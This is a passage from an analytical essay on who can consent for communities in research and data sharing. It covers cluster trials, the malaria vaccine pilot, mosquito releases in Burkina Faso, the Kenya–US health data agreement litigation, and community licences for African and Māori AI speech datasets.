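Researchers have tested community engagement far less than consent forms. In March 2016 the H3Africa network brought 34 people to a workshop in Stellenbosch to discuss how to evaluate it. Tindana, Campbell and colleagues (2017), in *Developing the science and methods of community engagement for genomic research*, report that many projects at the workshop had treated engagement as an afterthought and had not planned it so that it could be evaluated. They want projects to set goals at the start, hire dedicated staff, and go back to communities after three to six months instead of counting meeting attendance.

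Tindana and colleagues also point out that the goals can conflict. Engagement that teaches people they can refuse could slow recruitment, so a project that judges its engagement by enrolment will tend to count its best engagement as a failure.

None of the studies directly measured legitimacy, meaning whether the people who gave permission had the right to do so. Comprehension, retention and enrolment are useful measures, but all three can be high when the process is wrong. If a chief ordered everyone to join a well-explained trial, enrolment might be nearly full and follow-up excellent. Enrolment could also be zero because a village had properly used its veto. A survey can come closer to measuring legitimacy by asking residents whom they would accept as a decision-maker, and whether they would still accept that person after a decision they disliked, but acceptance is only part of legitimacy.

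A larger experiment could at least measure a leader's influence. Researchers could take 40 villages where the chief has given permission to enter and randomly choose 20 where the chief also speaks in favour of the study at the public meeting, while the other chiefs say only that the researchers may visit. Fieldworkers would then ask everyone in private whether they want to join, record every refusal, and note each household whose head turned the fieldworkers away. With 20 villages on each side, differences between villages should roughly cancel out, which they cannot do with one district on each side. If more people refused where the chief stayed neutral, that would show that an endorsement changes decisions. Researchers would still have to interview people who refused, and some who joined, to find out whether the endorsement worked through trust or fear.

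Neither these studies nor the Zanzibar survey on sharing health data asked anyone about AI. The fear that kept five Gambian compounds out of a trial would probably not arise if their records were used for AI, because copying a record takes no blood. The Gambian habit of seeing a research unit as a clinic would matter more, because patients give a hospital their details to get treatment and may not think of it as a source of data for developers. A useful survey would ask patients whether they know that others could use their records to train software, whom they would tell if they objected, and whether anyone at home could overrule them.

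## Interventions that reach everyone in a place

Some interventions, like treating a village's only water supply, reach everyone in a place, so one person's refusal changes little or nothing. A hospital that installs software to sort every X-ray may put its patients in the same position. Public health researchers have long had to decide who can agree to such interventions, and their experience is more relevant to deploying AI than to training it.

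### Trials that randomise whole villages

Cluster randomised trials randomly assign whole villages, schools or clinics. Researchers use them when an intervention can't be limited to chosen individuals, such as a radio campaign against smoking, which reaches everyone who listens. They also use them to measure herd immunity, or to stop people in the comparison group from getting the treatment from their neighbours.

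A trial that randomises whole groups, such as villages, needs more participants than one that randomises individuals, because members of a group tend to resemble each other and so provide less information than the same number of strangers. If each group has *m* members, and ρ is the share of all variation that lies between groups, the trial needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many people. With 20 villages of 100 people and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 5.95, so the 2,000 participants provide about as much information as 336 people randomised individually.

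Some researchers may accept this drawback because they think randomising groups excuses them from seeking individual consent. *The Ottawa Statement* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012), the main ethical guidance for these trials, calls that belief mistaken. *Ethical issues in cluster randomized trials conducted in low- and middle-income countries* (Choko, Roshandel and colleagues, 2020) describes a heart disease trial in Iran that shows why. The researchers randomised 236 villages because people there shared medicines, but each person over 50 could still choose whether to take the pill. Almost 80 percent of the population could not read, so staff explained the trial aloud and recorded each person's answer. An individual's refusal would mean much less in a trial of a radio campaign, though researchers may still need people's consent to collect data about them.

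### What a gatekeeper may permit

Under the Ottawa Statement, a gatekeeper may give or refuse permission for a group to enter a trial that could substantially affect its interests. A head teacher, for example, may decide whether a school has enough staff to take part. The gatekeeper's position must carry authority over this kind of decision, and the group's members must recognise that authority.

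A gatekeeper may not consent on behalf of a group's members. Weijer and colleagues reason that a person can properly consent for someone else only if they know that person's values well, and that we normally allow it only when the other person cannot decide. A chief does not know the values of 2,000 villagers, most of whom can decide for themselves. Researchers should also consult the group, but they may reject its suggestions for good reasons.

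When individual consent is not feasible, the Ottawa Statement, like the international codes, allows only a research ethics committee to waive it, and only for studies of minimal risk. So a chief's agreement does not count as the villagers' consent, even when they cannot refuse the intervention.

Practice has been less consistent. In *Participant Informed Consent in Cluster Randomized Trials*, a survey of trial authors, 60 said their trial had someone acting as guardian of the group. When asked whether that person had authority to consent for everyone in the group, 16 said yes and 15 said no. Goldstein, Shaw and colleagues (2026) reviewed stepped-wedge trials, in which groups start an intervention at different times until all of them have it. A hospital group might well introduce software this way. Among the reports that discussed patients' consent, almost half stated that researchers had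 waived it or not obtained it, and many gave no clear reason. The Ottawa Statement is being updated, and *Gaps in the Ottawa Statement* (2025) lists the new issues the update should cover.

### The malaria vaccine pilot

The largest dispute over these rules concerned RTS,S, the first licensed malaria vaccine. An earlier trial had shown that it prevented many cases of malaria. But vaccinated children in the trial had more meningitis and cerebral malaria, and vaccinated girls died at about twice the rate of girls in the comparison group (2.3 percent against 1.1 percent). European regulators thought these differences were probably due to chance. The World Health Organization recommended a pilot before wider use.

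*Feasibility, safety, and impact of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine* (Asante, Mathanga and colleagues, 2024) describes how the health authorities of Ghana, Kenya and Malawi divided the pilot regions into 158 areas of about 100,000 people each. From 2019, half the areas offered the vaccine with other childhood vaccines, and the other half waited. Statisticians listed balanced ways to divide the areas, and a community representative in each country picked one at random. This made the lottery more open, but it did not give the representatives a say in whether an area should take part.

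In February 2020 the BMJ published *WHO’s malaria vaccine study represents a “serious breach of international ethical standards”*, in which Doshi reported that nobody was telling parents in the pilot that their children were in a study. WHO relied on "implied" consent. Health workers publicised the vaccination and took a child's presence at the session as agreement. Charles Weijer, lead author of the Ottawa Statement, said this was "no consent at all", because nobody could be sure that parents had received the information or understood it. The training material WHO had shared with the countries mentioned meningitis and cerebral malaria but not the deaths among girls.

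WHO replied that the pilot was introducing an approved vaccine and was not research. WHO's question-and-answer page *Malaria* (2020) adds that health workers told communities that the vaccine was being piloted and explained its benefits and risks, and that parents could decline it as they could any other vaccine. Borfitz (2020), in *WHO Malaria Vaccine 'Rollout' In Africa Raises Ethical Questions*, reports two further points in WHO's defence, that four ethics committees had approved the evaluation and that researchers sought consent before collecting data beyond routine care.

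The bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman called the malaria vaccine's approval a "red herring", since researchers often run trials of approved treatments and still ask for consent. WHO had also registered the evaluation in a public database of clinical studies. Kimmelman's best argument is that a health service that only wanted to protect children would probably have started where malaria is worst. The vaccine instead went first to areas chosen by lottery, because random selection gives better evidence about safety. WHO also had a lottery because doses were scarce and chance is a fair way to share them.

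If the pilot was research, a waiver of consent would have been hard to justify. Brown (2020), in *Is “Implied Consent” Ethically Permissible in WHO’s Malaria Vaccine Pilot Introduction?*, applied the conditions in the international guidelines and concluded that the possible harms were clearly more than minimal. Asking for consent would also have been a real burden on nurses, but it was probably practicable. Each area had about 4,000 births a year, so a ten-minute conversation per child would have taken about 670 hours a year, or 13 hours a week across all the clinics in a district.

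van der Graaf, Macklin and colleagues, in *Integrating public health programs and research after the malaria vaccine implementation program*, also judged that the pilot had a substantial research component and had not met the requirements for consent and ethical review. They wanted WHO to tell parents, including those whose children had already had the vaccine, which questions were still open. Their finding on review seems to conflict with the four committees' approval. Part of the explanation may be that the BMJ asked WHO whether its own committee had waived individual consent, and WHO did not answer directly.

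Asante and colleagues found no sign of the three dangers after two years, and after 46 months the vaccine's introduction had averted about one in eight deaths among young children. A frightening consent form might have kept some parents away. But the evaluation was needed because nobody knew the result in 2019, and a parent who hears "we are still checking whether this is safe for girls" can weigh that for herself. A community decision could not have taken the place of asking parents, because each parent was at the clinic and could be asked.

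### Agreement to release mosquitoes in Bana

A household cannot opt out of a mosquito release on its own, because the mosquitoes may fly into any house. Target Malaria, a research consortium with core funding from the Gates Foundation, hopes to reduce malaria with gene drives, genetic changes that pass to more offspring than ordinary inheritance would allow. As a first step, it planned to release sterile male mosquitoes without a gene drive in Bana, a village of about 130 family compounds in western Burkina Faso. Male mosquitoes do not bite, and these would leave no offspring. Scientists would learn how long the males lived and how far they flew, but the release would not protect anyone from malaria.

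*Small-scale release of non-gene drive mosquitoes in Burkina Faso* (Pare Toe, Barry and colleagues, 2021) is the project's own account of how it sought agreement. The team first studied how the village made decisions, through 35 interviews and 15 group discussions. It then drew up a list of possible representatives, checked it with women, young people and ethnic minorities, and asked a meeting of the whole village to confirm it. An ethics committee reviewed the procedure before anyone signed.

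The villagers and researchers had long discussions about how to record the decision, because the villagers valued a person's word and the researchers needed written evidence. They settled on a four-page form with an information sheet. In 2018 the chief, a councillor and two officers of the village development council signed it for the village.

The project also checked whether people understood what their representatives were agreeing to. In 2017, two people from the wider consortium and one outsider audited the work and found good understanding in Bana but gaps in the team's analysis of power within the community. Early in 2019 the team surveyed Bana's households, usually by interviewing the head. Between 56 and 60 percent could describe the release (the published percentage doesn't match the counts behind it), and 143 of 148 people supported it. The representatives then confirmed their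 approval aloud, and on 1 July 2019 the team released about 6,400 sterile males.

Each household in the project could refuse to let researchers spray its rooms to collect mosquitoes, but the village decided on the release. According to Pare Toe and colleagues, no villager raised an individual right to refuse the release. Still, up to five of the 148 people surveyed did not support it, and the mosquitoes flew around their homes as well. This is one of the few cases in the record where a community's consent applied to members who had not consented themselves.

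The evidence of support has a weakness, because people may have been reluctant to disappoint the project. The interviewers worked for the institute that wanted to release the mosquitoes, and the project had trained 43 young villagers to help collect insects. Pare Toe and colleagues accept that the audit was an internal check and that who sets the criteria matters as much as who applies them.

### The critics and the government's halt

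Critics found much less understanding. In October 2018 a small group, including Ali Tapsoba of the organisation Terre à Vie, visited Bana, as well as a neighbouring village and the nearby city. Klima der Gerechtigkeit's *Burkina Faso’s Mosquito Controversy* (2018) reports that many people were worried about the risks and did not know important details, such as who paid for the project. The visitors were campaigners on a short trip, so their account needs as much caution as the project's. But the complaint about funding is specific, and Pare Toe and colleagues do not include the funder in their list of what the information sheet covered.

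ETC Group (2018), an organisation that monitors new technologies, argued that the work fell far short of the consent that the UN biodiversity convention had just called for. The convention's conditions apply to gene drive organisms, which the 2019 release did not involve but which the project eventually wanted to use. The African Centre for Biodiversity (2025) later made more serious accusations, alleging that the project had used intimidation and false promises and had divided communities.

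Target Malaria announced a revised procedure for the next phase, which would use fertile males that father mostly male offspring, in *Our community agreement model* (2023). In July 2025 two national agencies and the health ethics committee approved a release, and the villages concerned agreed. On 11 August the team released 16,000 males at Souroukoudingan, according to ISAAA's *Burkina Faso Suspends Field Trials of GM Mosquito* (2025).

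A week later the authorities ordered the team to stop, and on 22 August the research ministry ended the project. APAnews' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* reports that the ministry had sealed the facilities and said it would destroy the remaining samples. Patinvoh (2025), in *Burkina*, notes that the announcement gave no reasons. AFP's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025) places the decision alongside other pressure the military government has put on non-governmental organisations. As with the trials that governments stopped after protests, the state's refusal overrode everyone else's agreement, which in this case included the villages'.

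### When a village's yes could stand in for consent

In Bana, community authorisation mostly took the place of individual consent, and several features of the case made that defensible. The scientists could not confine the mosquitoes to compounds that agreed to the release. If approving it had been a mistake, the harm would have been small and temporary because the males were sterile. The villagers had confirmed who would speak for them on this question, which largely meets both of the Ottawa Statement's tests for a gatekeeper. Inside people's homes, where refusal was possible, the project let each household decide.

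The argument gets weaker as these features disappear. Fertile mosquitoes can pass their modification on, so a village that changes its mind cannot end the experiment. A gene drive would be meant to spread, and would reach people the chief of Bana does not represent. The vaccine pilot lacked the first feature, because a nurse can vaccinate one child and not the next.

### A diagnostic model in a clinic

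Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, introduced AI Consult, a tool that uses an OpenAI language model to check a clinician's notes during a visit and warn of possible mistakes. The clinician still decides what to do. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it.

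| | Mosquitoes in Bana | Malaria vaccine pilot | AI Consult in Nairobi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could one person stay out? | No | Yes, by declining the injection | Yes, if the clinician works without the tool |
| Could a bad decision be reversed? | Yes, the males leave no offspring | Not for a child already vaccinated | The tool can be switched off, but not a wrong treatment already given |
| Who decided for the group? | Four signatories, then the regulators | Health ministries and regulators | The company that runs the clinics |
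| Had members accepted that body for this decision? | Yes, at a village meeting | Only indirectly, through elections | No |

The tool looks more like the vaccine than the mosquitoes. Clinicians saw patients in the comparison group without it, so a clinic could offer the same to a patient who objects. She might be unwise to refuse a tool that reduces errors, but patients are allowed to refuse good treatment too. The clinic's managers can decide to buy the software, as a head teacher can enter a school in a trial, but that decision is not the patient's consent. The patients of a private clinic have no council that could decide for them, although the clinic could consult them.

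The Ottawa Statement offers a way around this. When researchers train doctors in better practice, it does not count their patients as research participants, because each doctor still owes them loyalty. A hospital might apply the same reasoning to software that only advises doctors, but unlike a training course, the software processes a particular patient's notes and comments on her diagnosis. That makes it closer to a change in the care itself, and the Ottawa Statement does count patients as participants in trials of that kind.

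Other uses of AI are more like the case of Bana. Suppose a district hospital receives 60 chest X-rays each morning, and its only radiologist can read 20 before noon. The hospital installs a model that puts the most suspicious images first. A patient can ask the hospital not to run the model on her X-ray, but this does not bring back the old queue, because the other patients will still move ahead of her or behind her according to their scores. If she arrived tenth and 15 later arrivals get high scores, she may wait until the afternoon, perhaps with tuberculosis that the model would have caught.

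A collective decision makes sense here because all the patients share one queue. The hospital would need a body that patients accept as able to make that decision, and the elected district council might qualify if it asked them first. The council could insist that a nurse be able to move any patient forward and that the hospital publish how long people wait under the new system. It could not agree on patients' behalf to let the hospital send their X-rays to the developer, since each patient can still refuse that, just as each household in Bana could keep the researchers out of its rooms.

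The agreement should also cover only the model the council was told about, because a supplier can replace a model overnight and patients could not tell. Target Malaria went back to the villages before switching to a different kind of mosquito.

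## The Kenya–United States health data agreement in court

Kenya's national government is elected and represents far more people than a chief or a district council. In December 2025 it agreed to share health data with the United States for seven years, as part of a deal to pay for the treatment of HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Ordinary Kenyans had no say in the terms and could read them only after the signing. On 8 December 2026 the High Court declared the deal unconstitutional.

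### What the two governments signed

For decades the US Agency for International Development (USAID) ran much of the American health aid that Kenya's clinics relied on. The Trump administration dismantled the agency in 2025 and began offering governments direct agreements under its "America First" global health strategy. Kenya signed the first of these, a cooperation framework, on 4 December. The United States would provide up to $1.6 billion over five years, and Kenya would raise its own health spending by $850 million. According to *Kenya to share only aggregate health data with U.S. under Sh323bn deal* (Kahenda, 2025), $1.104 billion of the US money was for supplies such as HIV drugs, malaria tests and mosquito nets, and $175 million was for data systems.

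The two governments signed a data sharing agreement alongside the framework. *Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement* (Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula, 2026) is the closest legal analysis of the agreement. Maleche and Wafula work for KELIN, a Kenyan health rights organisation that has pressed for stronger safeguards, but the paper covers the protections as well as the gaps. People Daily's *Kenya and United States sign 7-year data sharing agreement* (2025) quotes further terms.

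| Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|
| Data | Aggregate figures from national digital health systems, and results of US-supported programmes |
| Systems and users | A list for the two governments to draw up together |
| Duration | Seven years, against five for the funding |
| American use of the data | Only for activities and metrics in the cooperation framework |
| Ownership | Kenya alone, including intellectual property |
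| Conflict of laws | Kenyan law prevails |
| Data breaches | A duty on the United States to inform Kenya |
| Publications | Kenyan co-authors and approval |
| Benefits from the data | Left to separate agreements |
| AI | Nothing |

Aggregate figures are totals, such as the number of people in a county who take HIV drugs. Ouma Oluga, the senior official for medical services, said American officials would have to request data and state a purpose, and both the Digital Health Agency and the data commissioner would have to approve. That resembles H3Africa's access committee, except that officials would make the decision. But People Daily reports that Kenya would also supply login credentials "where appropriate", which sounds more like ongoing access to some systems.

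Kenya refused part of what the United States wanted. Devex's *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal* reports that the government did not sign a specimen-sharing agreement, although the United States had sought 25 years of such sharing in its template. Kenya would consider individual requests instead.

### What the terms leave open

Kenya's promise not to hand over individual-level data applies only "to the maximum extent practical", which allows for exceptions. Totals can also reveal a person's health status. If a small clinic's dashboard shows 41 patients on HIV treatment on Monday and 42 on Tuesday, anyone who knows who Tuesday's only new patient was can infer that patient's HIV status.

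Protection also depends on where the records are aggregated. In KELIN's *Joint CSO Advocacy on Kenya USA Health Framework* (2025), civil society organisations asked whether Kenya would aggregate the data before sending them or American systems would do so on arrival. In the second case, patients' individual records would already have left the country. The organisations also asked which Kenyan agencies could see the underlying records, since a leak to a local employer may harm a patient more than an analyst's use of the records in Washington.

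Analysts disagree about whether the agreement limits how the data can be used. Munga and Mosero (2026), in *Kenya's Health Deal Is a Stress Test*, find no binding restriction on secondary use, whereas Maleche and colleagues describe an express ban on using the data beyond the framework. The terms that People Daily quotes support Maleche and colleagues' account of the wording. Munga and Mosero are right that the limits would be hard to enforce, and Maleche and colleagues agree that compliance would rest largely on goodwill.

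Kenya might not have had a contract to sue on. According to *US-Kenya health deal* (Obadha, 2025), the document's paragraph on legal status provides that it is not an international agreement and creates no rights or obligations under international or local law. Kenyan courts can be effective against a company. In 2025, one ordered Worldcoin, which had collected biometric data from around 300,000 Kenyans, to delete all of it. But a similar order to a US government department would probably achieve little.

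The agreement has no terms on AI. Shirley Genga, a legal scholar, objects in JURIST's *Kenya's Health Data Deal With the US* that it ignores that AI can re-identify people in anonymised data. It also ignores that models can retain what they have extracted, so someone can keep using it without the original records. Munga and Mosero add that Kenyan data could end up in the large biomedical datasets that companies use to train models, because the agreement neither authorises nor prohibits using pathogen data beyond health cooperation. African Business' *US aid-for-data deals meet African resistance* (2026) presents AI training as a motive for the deals, but this is the magazine's interpretation, and it cites no term to support it.

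The worry about AI training is modest if the data really are totals. A model can't learn to read chest X-rays from the number of tuberculosis cases in each county. It could learn to forecast outbreaks, though, and the United States could reasonably call that disease surveillance, which the framework covers. Such a model could still harm a group if, for example, insurers used its forecasts to raise premiums across a whole county. Developers could do much more with individual records, if any were shared under the exception for impractical cases.

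### From suspension to appeal

The Consumers Federation of Kenya (COFEK) and Okiya Omtatah, the senator for Busia County, each challenged the agreement in the High Court within a week of its signing. They objected to the lack of public participation and parliamentary approval, and to the privacy risks. According to Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026), COFEK also argued that no Kenyan court or regulator could recall the data once they were abroad.

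JURIST's *Kenya dispatch* describes two suspensions that followed. On 11 December Justice Bahati Mwamuye suspended the deal only "insofar as it provides for or facilitates" the sharing of health data, as quoted by MyJoyOnline. On 19 December Justice Chacha Mwita suspended the whole framework, including the money for treatment. Mwamuye's order fitted the complaint better, because the transfer of data was the harm that could not be undone. African Business reports that the aid depended on the data, so even his order might have put the money at risk.

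COFEK then tried to withdraw its petition, but Justice Patricia Nyaundi refused in April 2026 after the Katiba Institute, which was also challenging the deal in court, objected. According to allAfrica's *Kenya*, Nyaundi ruled that courts must keep control of constitutional petitions filed in the public interest. No one had elected COFEK to represent Kenya's patients, so it could hardly be entitled to drop their case. The court consolidated COFEK's petition with Omtatah's.

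The government meanwhile asked the Court of Appeal to lift Mwita's suspension, and the court did so on 12 May. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports the reasons the court gave in October. The government had argued that the suspension threatened programmes serving about 1.4 million people and that interrupted treatment could lead to drug-resistant HIV and tuberculosis. The three judges agreed that patients might die, "which is an irreversible consequence". They also thought that if the money went elsewhere in the meantime, the government would have no framework left to restore by winning its appeal.

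The opponents replied that the government had increased its own funding to cover any shortfall. The published figures make that doubtful, at least for supplies. The United States planned to spend about $221 million a year on them. Kenya's promised increase of $850 million averages $170 million a year. Even if the government had spent all of it on drugs, tests and nets, it would have been about $51 million a year short.

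Both sides could point to irreversible harm, and the court gave priority to the patients. That seems right for a temporary order, since a missed course of HIV drugs can kill, while a leaked county total usually can't. But the judges stressed that they were deciding only whether the programme could run in the meantime. They observed that no court had yet declared it unconstitutional, and they left the questions about privacy and Parliament's role for the full hearing.

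### What the High Court decided

In November, the American envoy Carla Benini still insisted that the data were anonymised, according to The Rio Times' *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal* (2026). On 8 December, Nyaundi declared both the framework and the data sharing agreement void with immediate effect.

The reports agree that the process leading to the agreements was a ground for the ruling. Article 10 of Kenya's constitution binds state officials to national values that include public participation, transparency and accountability. According to KELIN's notice of the judgment (2026), the court found that the steps leading to both agreements breached that article. Nyaundi held that the deal was not a treaty and that Parliament did not have to ratify it. But she held that it was still a binding bilateral agreement, and that the executive could not commit the people of Kenya to one without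 meaningful public participation. Treating the deal as binding is hard to reconcile with its paragraph on legal status, but otherwise a government could escape its constitution by writing that its promises are not binding.

Privacy appears to have been a further ground. ABC News' *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal* (2026) reports a separate ruling that the data sharing agreement violated the constitution. A Ghanaian newspaper's account, The New Statesman's *Court declares Kenya US health funding deal unconstitutional* (2026), gives more detail. Nyaundi rejected the government's argument that the shared data would mainly be aggregated and anonymised and so could not identify anyone. She also rejected its argument that the case was premature, holding that constitutional protection covers credible threats as well as completed violations. She held that the government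 could not decide alone, without enough public oversight, to share health data, which Kenyan law classes as a national strategic asset.

KELIN was still waiting for the full text when it published its notice, so this description of the reasoning on privacy relies on press reports of what Nyaundi read out. The government could fix a failure of participation by publishing a draft, holding hearings and signing again, but if the terms themselves violate privacy, it would also have to change them.

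The attorney general and the data commissioner's office asked for a 30-day stay, which the government said it needed for diplomatic and legislative consultations, but Nyaundi refused. Reports from that day mention no appeal against the judgment, though the government had already gone to the Court of Appeal once over the deal. If it returns there, the argument about patients' lives will be as strong as before, but the judges can no longer say that no court has found the framework unconstitutional.

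### How other African governments answered

By the end of October 2026 the United States had signed 36 such agreements, 25 of them with African countries. African Business reported in July that Ghana, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe had rejected the offer or paused talks, citing concerns about privacy and sovereignty. Nigeria signed, although Ayoade Alakija, one of its health envoys, had called the deals "a recolonisation of our health system".

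Zimbabwe's government gave the fullest explanation for its refusal. Nick Mangwana, a senior official in the information ministry, said that the country would have supplied data and biological samples for years with no guarantee of access to any vaccine or treatment developed from them. The United States was also not offering its own epidemiological data in return. These objections concern benefit sharing, and a better offer would have resolved them without anyone asking Zimbabwean patients. Neither a government's refusal nor its signature therefore proves what its citizens want.

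Alberto Lemma, a researcher at the think tank ODI Global, wants African states to bargain together. They could ask for access to AI tools, cheaper use of the models and help with local research. He says a country that refuses to share its data loses nothing, which is true of the data alone but not of a deal that also pays for HIV drugs. The poorest countries will probably find it hardest to refuse, and they may also have the weakest data protection laws. According to Semafor's *Kenya pushes back as US eyes more African health deals*, leaders in countries with less strict laws will probably face little effective opposition.

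### Whether a government can agree for its citizens

The Kenyan government has a better case than its critics allow. Voters elected it, it has to keep the clinics open, and nobody else could have negotiated with Washington. No health service asks each patient for consent before counting malaria cases. A donor may fairly want to know whether its drugs reached anyone, and Oluga said the data were partly for accountability to American taxpayers. He also said that the data commissioner had approved the deal. A woman with HIV would almost certainly agree to be counted in a county total if refusing meant losing her tablets.

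This explains why the government wanted an agreement, but not why it kept the terms from the public. Munga and Mosero report that implementation of these deals was due to begin in April 2026, four months after Kenya signed. A month of public hearings would have fitted into that time without interrupting anyone's treatment. Washington may have been in a hurry, but that is a poor excuse for a government that claims to speak for its people not to tell them what it is about to sign.

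An elected government can settle some matters for the whole nation, such as who owns the national statistics and what the country gets in return for sharing data. It has to do this in public, because voters cannot hold ministers to account for terms they have never seen. The argument over the Ebola vaccine trials in Ghana in 2015 at least reached parliament.

A patient's claim over her own record is different, because neither a government nor a district council can waive it for her. A parliament can override it by law, and Kenya's parliament had already passed laws on the subject. Munga and Mosero read the Digital Health Act of 2023 as letting health data leave the country only in limited cases, such as when a patient travels abroad for treatment. If they are right, a minister agreed to more than the elected legislature had allowed, and the argument from democracy counts against the deal.

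A defender of the agreement could answer that those laws protect personal records and do not cover truly aggregated data. This answer works only if the data are anonymous, which is why it matters so much who aggregates them and when. The Article 10 ground does not depend on anonymity, because Kenyans had a right to take part in the decision even if nobody could identify a patient from the data.

The government's interests also differ from those of its patients, because the state receives the money while patients bear the risk of exposure. Maleche and colleagues fear that people with HIV or tuberculosis will avoid testing if they think officials may misuse their data. They give no figures for how many would, and no one seems to have asked patients in Kenya about this deal. In the advisory KELIN published, the civil society organisations wanted the government to regularly consult tuberculosis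 survivors and people living with HIV on how it designs and uses the data systems. That seems the least the government could do, since these groups stand to lose the most if the deal fails or the data leak.

Hearings before a new agreement would mean little if people could refuse the data terms only by giving up the medicines. The two governments could sign one agreement for treatment, with quarterly totals to show that the drugs arrived, and a separate one for access to the national data systems. Kenyans could then reject the data agreement without putting anyone's treatment at risk.

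## AI datasets under community control, and proposals for more

Kenya's health data agreement did not mention AI, and patients had no part in writing it. By contrast, some people who record languages have set terms for AI developers before releasing any data. Groups in New Zealand, Kenya and South Africa have written their own licences to do this, and all three began with speech data.

Developers train speech recognition software on recordings paired with transcripts, which are scarce for most languages. Speakers of a small language who hold a good collection may therefore have more bargaining power than hospital patients do, but only until someone else makes another collection.

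### Te Hiku Media and Māori speech

Te Hiku Media began in 1990 as a Māori radio station in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand. It belongs collectively to five iwi (tribes), represented by trustees. In its own account, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*, the organisation traces its technical work to a meeting in May 2013, where elders and other native speakers confirmed that its purpose was to keep the region's Māori language alive. Te Hiku later digitised thousands of hours of old broadcasts. Transcribing them by hand was slow, so in 2018 it won public funding to teach computers the language.

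Te Hiku asked people to record themselves reading Māori sentences, and within ten days in 2018 it had over 300 hours of speech. The project led to a tool that transcribes Māori automatically and to the first synthetic Māori voice.

Te Hiku describes itself as the guardian of the data, not its owner, and its Kaitiakitanga licence is named after the Māori word for guardianship. Any benefit from the data must go back to the people it came from, and Te Hiku handles requests for access according to Māori custom. It does not release the data openly because most Māori lack the resources to profit from open technology, so others would gain more.

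A separate licence covers the interface that lets other companies' software use Te Hiku's tools. Kukutai (2024) explains that users must sign a binding agreement not to use the tools for surveillance or tracking, to mine Māori data, or to build collections of Māori text or speech. The last ban matters most for AI because, without it, a competitor could run years of Māori broadcasts through the transcription tool and train its own model on the output.

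The Kaitiakitanga licence has spread a little beyond Te Hiku. Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* makes it the default, with Te Hiku's permission, for Māori cultural content developed with a New Zealand government lab. Te Hiku's account gives no figure for money earned under the licence and mentions no enforcement.

The licence doesn't bind developers who get Māori speech elsewhere. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on audio from the web, and it could transcribe Māori. Te Hiku's staff objected that a foreign company had taken the language without asking Māori. But OpenAI had no agreement with Te Hiku, so to bring a claim, Te Hiku would probably have had to show that its own recordings were in the training data, which is hard for outsiders to establish.

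### The Nwulite Obodo licence

The law scholars Chijioke Okorie, in South Africa, and Melissa Omino, in Kenya, developed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) with other researchers and people who make African datasets. The group launched it in Dakar in September 2024, according to *NOODL*, a project page from CIPIT, the Kenyan research centre that helped to draft the licence.

In *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, Okorie and Omino (2025) object that standard open licences give everyone the same terms. They give a fictional example based on conversations with African researchers. Four friends and their collaborators build a text dataset in 20 African languages, and their funder releases it under CC0, a tool that waives all rights. A global company quickly turns the data into a translation product that local schools can't afford.

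The friends in the story still have the data and could build a cheaper product, but a company with more computers and staff gets to market first. A licence can slow that company down or make it pay, but it gives the friends computers only if the payment comes in that form.

The Nwulite Obodo licence has two tiers. People in developing countries, meaning any country the World Bank does not class as high-income, may use the data free, but must share any adapted version under the same licence. People elsewhere have the same duty to share and must also provide a benefit before they use the data. The dataset's provider chooses the benefit, which can be money, access to computers or an equal role in the work.

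According to the summary in CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, a user who breaks the terms loses the licence automatically but can regain it by correcting the breach within 30 days. Otherwise the licence is irrevocable, so a community that changes its mind cannot withdraw the data from anyone who has kept to the terms.

The rule on commercial use is unclear. CIPIT and the licence's two drafters say that users in developing countries may sell products made from the data only outside developing countries. Dholuo, the first language to use the licence, is spoken mostly in western Kenya and northern Tanzania. On this reading, a start-up in Kisumu could sell a Dholuo voice assistant in London but not in Kenya or Tanzania. Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL: An experiment in equitable data licensing*, finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. The drafters should settle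 this quickly, since the licence was supposed to help local companies.

### The first Dholuo dataset

The licence's first dataset came from Maseno University in western Kenya. Mozilla Data Collective's information page for the dataset, *DhoNam* (2025), describes 51 hours of speech from 59 adults, who read sentences aloud on their phones in October and November 2025. Organisers told speakers how people would use the recordings and which licence would apply, and each speaker agreed individually. Users may not try to identify speakers, clone their voices or pass the dataset on.

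The licence requires users in rich countries to provide a benefit, but the page's wording is weaker. It says only that they are "encouraged" to form partnerships that help Dholuo speakers. It suggests language apps, scholarships and support for community businesses but sets no amount.

Even if the amount were fixed, someone would have to decide who gets it. Suppose a company in Berlin pays $50,000. If the 59 speakers divide it equally, each gets about $847. If the money belongs to all five million or so speakers of Dholuo, each person's share is one cent, so only a shared project makes sense. The licence's designers offer a form, the African Dataset Creation Split Sheet, on which contributors record their shares at the start. The form helps divide money among the people who made a dataset, but not between them and the language's other speakers.

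Tarkowski reviewed the licence for Open Future, a European think tank, in April 2026. He counted one dataset released under it and called the licence an experiment. He found the terms on benefits underdeveloped and left open what a community could do if a company broke them. He pointed out that China falls in the favoured tier because the World Bank does not class it as high-income, although some of the largest AI companies are Chinese. He described no payment or other benefit from a user. Mozilla had supported the licence's development and commissioned the review, which makes these criticisms more credible.

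The company in Berlin can also get Dholuo speech elsewhere. Mozilla Data Collective's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* contains 120 hours from 46 speakers, free to everyone under CC0, though contributors have validated only 30 of those hours. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* announces an openly licensed speech collection that includes Dholuo. Google's partner institutions keep ownership of the data they collected, but ownership matters little once anyone may use the data. *AfriVoices-KE* (2026) describes another 3,000 hours across five Kenyan languages, including Dholuo. A benefit requirement on 51 hours will raise money only if those hours offer something the other collections lack.

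### Esethu and isiXhosa speech

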